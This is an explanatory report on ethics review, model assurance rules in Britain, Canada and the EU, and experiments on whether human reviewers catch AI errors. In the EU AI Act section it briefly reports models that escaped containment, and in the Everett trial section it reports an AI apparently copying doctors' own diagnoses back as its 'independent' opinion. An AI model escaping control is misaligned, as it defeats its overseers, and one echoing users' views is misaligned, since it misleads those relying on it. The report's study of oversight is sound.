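Universities have had ethics committees for much longer than police forces have, but the university committees mostly protect research participants. In the United States they are called institutional review boards (IRBs). The federal rules that govern them grew out of scandals in which doctors experimented on vulnerable people without proper consent. A board checks whether participants have consented, whether the risks to them are reasonable and whether the researchers will keep their information private.

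A board's remit largely excludes harm to people outside the study. Under the federal rules, an IRB weighing the risks of a study "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. One advantage is that a board can't block a study because its members dislike what politicians might do with the results.

The rule leaves a large gap for AI research. Suppose a team trains a model to find informal settlements in public satellite images, hoping to help aid agencies. A government could use the same model to decide which homes to demolish. Because the team interviews nobody and collects no private information, the project may involve no "human subjects", in which case the IRB would have nothing to review even though thousands of people could lose their homes.

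### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It began with a large AI grant programme at the university and works as follows:

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the risks that the project poses to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explains how the team will reduce them.
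2. The grant programme judges the scientific merit of the proposals in the usual way.
3. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statements. It can accept a statement or send comments and ask the team to revise its plans.
4. The programme releases the money only after the team has completed the review.

In the satellite example, the team might promise to release its maps only to vetted aid agencies, and only at a resolution too coarse to identify single homes. A panel member who studies housing might point out that someone could still use these maps to plan the demolition of a whole district, and ask for a better plan. The team could make its promise, and the panel member could object to it, without knowing how the model recognises a roof.

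The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. The issues it raised most often were possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in planning the research, the risk that others would misuse the results, and data sets that represented some groups poorly. Most of these issues are about whom a project will affect and how, rather than how its software works.

In a survey, 58% of the responding researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to submit future projects to it (87% to 100%). These intervals are wide because the sample was small. They correspond to about 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence.

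The results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed and ran the review. The researchers who answered also had a reason to be positive, since they might want another grant from the same programme. A researcher can also honestly report that the review influenced a project even when the change was minor. In a stronger study, independent experts would compare the plans from before and after review without knowing which was which, then check a few years later whether the teams had done what they promised.

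The AI programme kept the requirement in later rounds, and other Stanford programmes, including some outside AI, have adopted it. We cannot tell from the first-year survey whether the review works as well outside AI, or whether researchers who have been through it several times still think hard about their statements or just use phrases they have learned will satisfy the panel.

### What control of the money changes

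The Stanford panel reviews every project in the programmes it covers, because a team that skips the review gets no grant. It reviews them before work begins, when plans are easy to change. The West Midlands committee received the serious-violence model when its developers thought it was almost ready for use. By then they had spent months building it and had a strong reason to defend it.

But the Stanford panel loses its main leverage over a team once the grant is paid. The project can change direction after that, and an unforeseen risk may become obvious only once the model works. The West Midlands rules are better here because the committee can review a project again when the force decides how to use a model, and again when results come in. Publication also lets outsiders judge the committee's advice and see the contradictory figures for the modern slavery model.

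A police force could combine the two approaches by funding each stage of a project only after its ethics committee had approved it. This would give an unelected committee a veto over police work, which some people would reasonably oppose. A milder version would let the chief constable overrule the committee if they published their reasons before the money was released.

Neither version would cover an officer who uses a free chatbot, because the chatbot costs the force nothing. But if officers use Copilot through accounts that the force provides, the force could withhold access until its committee had agreed what officers may use it for, and withdraw access from anyone who broke the rules.

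## Government rules on who must review a model

West Midlands Police and Stanford set up their ethics reviews voluntarily, but some governments require checks on the models they use, even when nobody expects problems. Britain's main guidance followed the 2012 collapse of a rail contract that involved an ordinary financial model, not AI.

### The West Coast rail franchise

The Department for Transport was choosing a company to run trains on Britain's west coast main line for 15 years. A bidder that promised the government too much money might later abandon the contract, so if a bid looked risky, the department required the bidder's parent company to guarantee a loan that the franchise could draw on. The department decided how large the loan should be using a model that simulated 500 economic scenarios, aiming to keep the chance of default at or below 4.4%.

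In August 2012 the department announced that FirstGroup had beaten Virgin. Virgin went to court, and the government cancelled the competition that autumn. The Laidlaw Inquiry into the failure found that the model had mishandled inflation. Bidders' figures were in nominal terms, meaning the pounds people would actually pay each year. The model converted them to 2010 prices, which strips out inflation, and never converted the results back. Officials read the results as nominal, so the loans they considered were too small.

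Suppose a franchise will run £151 million short in 2024, and inflation averages 3% a year. In 2010 prices, the shortfall is:

£151 million / 1.03¹⁴ ≈ £100 million

An official who read this as 2024 pounds would ask for a loan £51 million too small. The inquiry estimated the understatement at roughly 50%, though the figure depended heavily on when a franchise was likely to fail.

A finance specialist could have caught the error without reading the model. She could have entered an invented bid with a single certain shortfall of £151 million in 2024, then checked that the model produced a loan of that size. If it produced £100 million instead, she would have known that inflation was missing. Asking which year's prices the results were in might also have been enough.

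She could have found a second fault by comparing the model's settings with the department's published guidance. One setting was the elasticity, which describes how strongly revenue responds to the size of the economy. In the guidance, the department told bidders it would use 1.8 to adjust their revenues for risk, but the model used 1.4. If the economy turned out 10% smaller than expected, revenue would fall by 14% at 1.4 (because 0.9^1.4 = 0.86) and by 17% at 1.8. This difference greatly affected the loans. With an elasticity of 1.8, the chance of default could have been about 30% at the loan sizes the department chose.

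Interviews suggested that the model had some internal review, but the inquiry found no record of an audit. Even a correct model would not have saved the competition, because officials did not follow the model. Fourteen of them met in June 2012 to decide the size of the loans, and nobody mentioned the guidance requiring the department to use a set method. They chose figures they thought appropriate, which lowered FirstGroup's loan and raised Virgin's. An outside lawyer soon pointed out the guidance to the project's leader, but nobody formally reported the concern to senior officials. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also blamed unclear responsibilities and inadequate quality assurance.

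### The Aqua Book

The UK government's *The Aqua Book* (2015) set out how departments should check their analysis. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), applies to everything from simple calculations to AI, and defines four roles:

- The commissioner requests the analysis, explains what it is for and accepts it as fit for that purpose.
- The analyst designs the work, carries it out and does the first checks.
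- The assurer reviews those checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors.
- The approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer, and signs it off.

One person may fill several roles on a small project, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. A committee can fill a role as long as one individual is accountable for it. That rule would have helped in 2012, when witnesses disagreed about whether the committee or its chair had formally made the decision on the loans.

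The commissioner is often a policy official with no training in modelling. The Aqua Book gives commissioners duties rather than a list of questions, but those duties amount to asking:

- What will we decide with this, and what happens if it is wrong?
- How uncertain can the answer be before it stops being useful?
- Who checked the work, and were they independent of the people who did it?
- What should we not use it for?
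- When will the data or assumptions be out of date?

Asking the third question would have revealed that nobody could produce an audit of the rail model. Commissioners also have to use the analysis as specified, but the officials picked their own loan figures instead.

The amount of checking depends on risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it would do. A colleague's review may be enough for a simple calculation that plays a minor part in a decision. A complex model that determines a large contract may need outside experts or an external audit. If the risk of error is high, departments should reduce it or consider dropping the analysis. If they have to go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the risk.

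The 2025 edition adds guidance on "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily understand, and includes most AI in this group. Because an assurer cannot follow such a model's reasoning, the guidance places more weight on its design and on having domain experts validate the outputs. Before building one, the analyst and commissioner should discuss whether it suits the problem. The analyst should then plan to test it on data not used in its development and consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. The approver has to confirm that somebody has dealt with the ethical issues, which may mean consulting an ethics committee. Regular reports on the model's "health" can show the commissioner if its performance declines.

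This is sensible advice, but much of it is optional. In the Aqua Book, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" means that a department must comply or explain why it hasn't. The Aqua Book requires an independent assurer, but referring an AI model to an ethics committee is only something the analyst "should" "consider". The guidance also doesn't specify how many domain experts should look at the outputs or what they should compare them with, so a department could satisfy the wording by showing an expert a few plausible results.

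Departments must also choose people who can find errors. The energy department trains staff partly by giving them a sabotaged model. Even established checks can fail, as when the Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department then commissioned and published an independent review.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers automated systems that make or support a federal government decision about a person or organisation, such as whether to grant a benefit. A department must complete an impact questionnaire before putting such a system into use, and the answers determine how much review the system needs.

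The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They include whom the decision affects, whether it can be reversed and what data the system uses. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as by consulting people or keeping records that an auditor could follow. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final results.

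| Level | Share of risk points | Minimum expert reviewers | Must a human make the final decision? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | No | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | One | No | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | One | Yes | The department's most senior official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

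*The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025.*

Canada's immigration department, for example, has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad. The software can find that a straightforward applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The assessment put the software at Level II, so the department needed at least one expert reviewer and had to tell applicants about the automation. The department chose to leave refusals to officers, which the directive did not require. At Level III, a human would have had to make every final decision, and the department's most senior official would have had to approve the system. At Level IV, two experts would have had to write independent reports, and ministers would have had to approve the system.

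The scoring can move a system down a level. Suppose a department's answers about a benefits system earn 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 / 169 = 45%

The system is now at Level II, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The change may reflect real improvements, but good records and wide consultation do not make up for losing a person who could reverse a wrong refusal.

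Departments that do not know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about reducing risk, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has not found out how its system might harm people can get a lower level than one that has.

The expert reviewer is supposed to catch such problems. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the questionnaire against the evidence and should stop if the answers need correcting. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself. Reviewers need at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience. The guide calls for both technical and ethical expertise, and few people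 have both. It requires only one reviewer at Levels II and III but strongly recommends using more.

Reviewers also do not have to reproduce the system's results, and they get access to the model only "where possible". A reviewer who relied only on documents could easily miss a coding error like the one in the West Midlands violence model.

### Do Canadian departments comply?

The little public evidence about compliance suggests that it has been patchy. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one. A department could therefore complete the questionnaire without knowing whether, for example, its bias testing was good enough.

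The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was meant to "increase and verify" compliance, which implies that the Secretariat could not already be sure of it.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed that before launching a system, departments send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the rules. It also proposed that they record complaints and human overrides, and use them to find faults. The second change would be especially useful because officers' repeated overrides for the same kind of applicant can expose a fault that no single case would reveal.

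Canada has also begun a public register of the government's AI systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials assembled the first version from published assessments, freedom-of-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The published assessments clearly did not cover all government AI. That does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the register also includes systems outside the directive's scope.

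### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The British and Canadian rules mostly concern system review before launch. Article 14 of the European Union's *AI Act* is mainly about the people who watch a system while it runs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and welfare. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the system and its risks, the overseers must be able to:

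- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The training need not be in machine learning, so a social worker who understands a welfare tool's limits and can overrule it could qualify.

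These duties cover access to information and the power to intervene, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. They do much less to ensure attention and proper motives, since knowing about automation bias does not by itself keep an overseer alert.

The Act is also vague about what overseers should look for. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that the Act warns against discrimination without specifying how to measure fairness. Amsterdam found that a model can seem biased against different groups depending on the measure used. An overseer told only to watch for bias would have to choose a measure alone or, more likely, use whichever one the supplier displays.

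The oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June, after pressure from industry and concern that official guidance would not be ready. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that member states' governments then agreed. The new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, is 2 December 2027, according to an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, cited by Tech Jack Solutions. AI built into products that safety laws already cover has a later deadline.

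A separate scientific panel advises on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes its members as independent experts appointed in June. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The alert allows but does not require the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order its provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The panel has also helped without a formal alert, by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The companies had to state whether the escapes affected the EU and what they had changed since.

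### Who picks the reviewer, and what happens next

| | Aqua Book | Canadian directive | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The department, which must keep the assurer separate from the analyst | The department, from several kinds of expert | The organisation using the system |
| What the public sees | A list of critical models, at least once a year, with some exemptions | The review or a plain-language summary, before launch | No general duty to publish overseers' findings |
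| What follows a bad finding | The analyst must respond, but the commissioner can accept a remaining risk | A senior official considers the report and the department's response before launch | The overseer can reject an output; for serious risks, the organisation must suspend use and inform the authorities |

In all three cases, the organisation that wants to use the model chooses the people who check it. Britain requires some independence inside the department. Canada goes further by asking reviewers to declare conflicts of interest and recommending experts from outside the department. But a department can still avoid a reviewer with a reputation for being difficult, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may soften the report.

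Canada's publication rule partly makes up for this because other experts can see whether a review was superficial. Departments can withhold the full report for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but they must justify the decision and publish a summary. Outsiders can use Britain's list to learn that a model exists and ask for more information, but departments do not have to publish what the assurer found.

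A bad review does not automatically stop a system in either country. Under the Canadian guide, a problem that a reviewer calls "major" is expected to need substantial changes before launch, but the department can still reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The EU rule is stronger once a system is running, because an organisation must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it creates a serious risk. This depends on the overseer noticing the risk and managers believing the overseer.

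### Does a human overseer legitimise a bad system?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks the evidence suggests otherwise, since reviewers often miss errors and sometimes override good advice. If so, requiring human review does little to prevent harm, but it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets suppliers and agencies blame the person who approved the output.

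Under Canada's table of levels, a department that proposes a Level III system must have a human make the final decision, but it does not have to show that this human will catch the system's mistakes. The human's presence may still reassure the senior official who approves the system.

Overseers sometimes succeed, as Allegheny County's screening staff did when the tool's scores were too low. Oversight can also serve purposes besides accuracy, such as the dignity, legitimacy and accountability that Teodorescu and colleagues mention. A person refused a benefit may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision. But these are weak arguments for oversight if the official has thirty seconds for each case and no real freedom to disagree.

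Another reply is to accept much of the evidence and design better institutions around fallible overseers. The legal scholar Johann Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust". An organisation would plan for the possibility that its overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit officials' powers and make them justify their decisions. The British rule that analysts cannot assure their own work is a modest example.

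Green's own proposal also relies on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight would work. The public would then be able to review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only if a democratic process approved it. Canada's published assessments and peer reviews provide part of this, but the public has no say in approval, and nobody has to test whether human oversight works.

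Democratic approval of every system would be slow, and probably excessive for software that sorts office post. Testing the staff who oversee a system would be much cheaper. Before launch, a department could plant known errors in a sample of past cases, much as Britain's energy department does with its sabotaged model, and count how many the staff find. If they found only a third, the department could not reasonably rely on their review to catch most errors after launch.

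## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Records from real offices rarely show how many errors a reviewer catches, because nobody knows the right answer in every case. Researchers could study this in Allegheny County only because a software fault had given some families the wrong score. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they inserted the errors deliberately. They can measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many correct outputs reviewers make wrong.

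### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong at a rate e. A reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and spoils a share f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table gives the result for a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs.

| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Final error rate |
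|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.97% | 3.37% |

This reviewer roughly halves the worst system's error rate but more than triples the best system's. Review reduces errors only if the system's error rate, e, is above f / (d + f), which here is 0.03 / 0.63, or 4.8%. A reviewer who reduces errors when a model is mediocre can therefore introduce more errors than they remove once the model improves, even if they review as well as before.

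The formula gives all errors equal weight. When a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm, review could be worthwhile even if it increased the total number of errors.

Older experiments fit this pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Current models are much stronger than the ones in those experiments, so cases where the AI is better are probably more common now.

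### Teachers with the answer in front of them

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with five answers already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had suggested the grade, then asked what grade the work deserved.

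When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 points, or 14% more, if they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

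The errors that teachers left in place under both the human and AI labels are more striking than the difference between the labels. A teacher who accepted the suggested grade would be off by 3 points. On average, teachers removed only about half of a harsh error, although they could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. They removed even less of a lenient error, leaving an average of 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. Some of the remaining error may be disagreement rather than carelessness, since a teacher might believe in partial credit or dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10.

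Goulas and colleagues think the AI label mattered because teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and the paper reports those ratings inconsistently. In one place it reports that teachers thought human graders were more able in both scenarios, and in another that the AI label made graders seem more able.

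Which teachers deferred most is also uncertain. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, but the paper itself notes that the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on dividing money fairly, in which reviewers did not show the same deference to AI. They were no more likely to overrule an AI's decision than a person's.

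### Errors that take knowledge to see

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a harder task than the counting the Greek teachers did. The participants, who were US residents recruited through an online platform and not experts in emissions, checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Each checked ten figures that were presented as extracted by an AI, although the researchers had written them. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

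Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, whereas someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

Reviewers also rejected a correct figure because they lacked knowledge. Only 21% accepted the AI's figure on one table, where recognising that it was right required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. These percentages come from very few tables, but they vary so widely that an organisation could learn little from a single catch rate. It needs the rate for the kinds of error its own system makes.

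The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy (68%) was about the same as that of the others (66%).

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures, so both d and f in the formula were higher. Scepticism helps when four figures in seven are wrong, but it might not when one in a hundred is. An organisation that chose sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could end up with more errors if its AI system was accurate.

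Medical experts have resisted bad AI advice better than laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. When the tool explained its reasoning in fluent prose, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests textbook knowledge alone is not enough.

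### Politics and large errors

Reviewers' values can also affect which errors they make. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people each reviewed 20 of an algorithm's decisions on whether locals and immigrants should receive financial support. The reviewers made more errors than the algorithm, and their political preferences influenced the type of error.

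There were so many participants that they were probably members of the public rather than welfare officers, who know the rules and answer to a manager. But welfare officers have political views too. An agency that measured only reviewers' overall error rates might not notice that one was too generous to immigrants and another too strict. It would have to calculate d and f separately for each group of applicants, much as Amsterdam did for its fraud model.

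Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment that casts doubt on a common justification for human review, that it protects against an AI system's worst mistakes. In it, 292 ETH Zurich students predicted other people's maths test scores from short profiles, with suggestions from a statistical model or from other people. They were less likely to adjust suggestions with large errors than those with small ones, and made smaller changes when they did. The students were not experts, and the profiles may not have contained enough information to show which suggestions were far off. Many overseers who see only a score and a short summary are in the same position.

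### Doctors who see a wrong diagnosis

In the best-known older experiment on doctors, wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got most of these cases wrong.

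Chatbots can mislead doctors who have been trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

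The average includes the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may have arisen because one group lacked correct advice in three cases, rather than because wrong advice misled it.

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers and sources given by CORA, a chatbot that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

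The published counts are detailed enough to treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA and work out d and f. In the 736 decisions, CORA's answer was wrong 92 times and right 644 times. When it was wrong, doctors ended with the right answer 31 times, so d was 34%. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer 67 times, so f was 10.4%. The final error rate was therefore:

0.125 × (1 − 0.34) + 0.875 × 0.104 = 17.4%

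This matches the doctors' 82.6% accuracy. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. The doctors learned a lot from it, but they would have done better on these questions by always accepting its answer.

Applying that lesson in a clinic would be risky. The questions came from public test sets, which may have been in the underlying model's training data. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, a version of CORA built on Llama 4 scored just 62%, even though the score counted only questions for which it had found enough evidence. The scores are not directly comparable because the answer formats differed, but a system that makes so many errors would leave doctors much more to correct.

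Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether CORA's sources supported its answer. Some doctors had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA. Of the 25 who thought no source supported CORA's answer, 23 kept their own. Of the 23 who thought at least one source supported it, only 8 kept their own. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were. Still, the results give overseers a reason not to treat a citation as proof, since a source can seem to support a wrong answer, for example because it describes a similar condition.

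### Better models, same quality

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a trial at Yale University in which people seem to have cancelled out the benefits of stronger AI. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating contracts with suppliers, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Most came from an online platform, but they had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants, and over 79% had at least three years' experience. Senior professionals graded the results out of 7.

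On tasks that involved analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Without human help, the weaker AI models scored around 3.3 to 3.7, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6 or slightly higher. But people scored about 4.35 whether they used a strong model or a weak one. People therefore seemed to improve the work of weak models and worsen that of strong ones.

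The trial does not quite establish Merali's conclusion that participants degraded the best models' output. Participants were using a chatbot to do a task, not reviewing a finished answer, and Merali collected the AI-only answers separately. A participant who asked the chatbot for help with one paragraph may never have seen the answer that would have scored 6. Poor use of the tool could explain the result as well as poor judgement of its output.

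Participants still benefited from stronger models, finishing about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models. An organisation might reasonably value that speed, but it should not assume that buying a better model will improve the quality of the work its staff sign off.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most common remedy for automation bias is for reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming a judgement. But deferring less helps only when the AI is wrong.

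*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US doctors, almost all specialists in internal medicine. The doctors scored 85% when they saw answers from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own, 82% when they saw them afterwards, and 75% without AI. The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90% and the researchers did not plant errors, so deferring to it usually helped.

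The trial also found a practical problem with having the doctor answer first. Doctors gave the AI their own diagnoses and then asked for its independent opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not been given them. The AI was apparently copying the doctor's answers, which makes its second opinion much less useful. Doctors should therefore record their initial diagnoses where the AI cannot access them.

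Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping the judgements separate throughout. One person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if at least two of the three would be right:

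- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Only the first person is right, and the second agrees: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064
- Only the AI is right, and the second person agrees: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144

The total is 92.8%, which is better than any of them alone. The second person has to look at only 26% of cases.

Errors are not independent in practice, because some cases are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues therefore recombined real decisions from ten earlier datasets, with 1,229 people in all. Some were experts, including dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies, while others judged book reviews or news headlines. The method was 4.45 points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tie-breaker often made the same mistake as the AI, whereas people who saw the AI's advice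 usually stuck to their own first answer.

The method produced more correct decisions overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would suit an organisation that wants the most correct decisions, but perhaps not one that employs reviewers mainly to stop the AI's mistakes. Nobody in these datasets was using the method, so a live trial might give different results. For example, the first person might take less care if they knew a colleague would settle any disagreement.

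### Incentives, training and warnings

Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. In the welfare experiments, clearer instructions and incentives for accuracy both reduced reviewers' errors, but reviewers still made more errors than the algorithm. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference. The bonus was small and most people could not win it. A larger one might have made participants count digits more carefully, but it could not have taught them the rules for reporting emissions. In Merali's trial, participants could double their pay by scoring at least 5 out of 7, but those with the best models still averaged about 4.35.

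General training in AI does not seem to protect people much against AI errors either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an earlier experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it and also got an overview of how to write prompts. Training that showed people real examples of a system's errors might do better than teaching them to use it, but these experiments did not test that.

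Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy in tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

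The trial does not show which part of the warning worked. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may detect such errors more easily than ones a model makes itself. If all the models had learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, the traffic light would be green despite the error. Doctors who relied on it might then look less carefully than they would without it.

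### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A model's confidence can also be used to decide which cases people review. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its results too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was unsure, its advice made the radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors.

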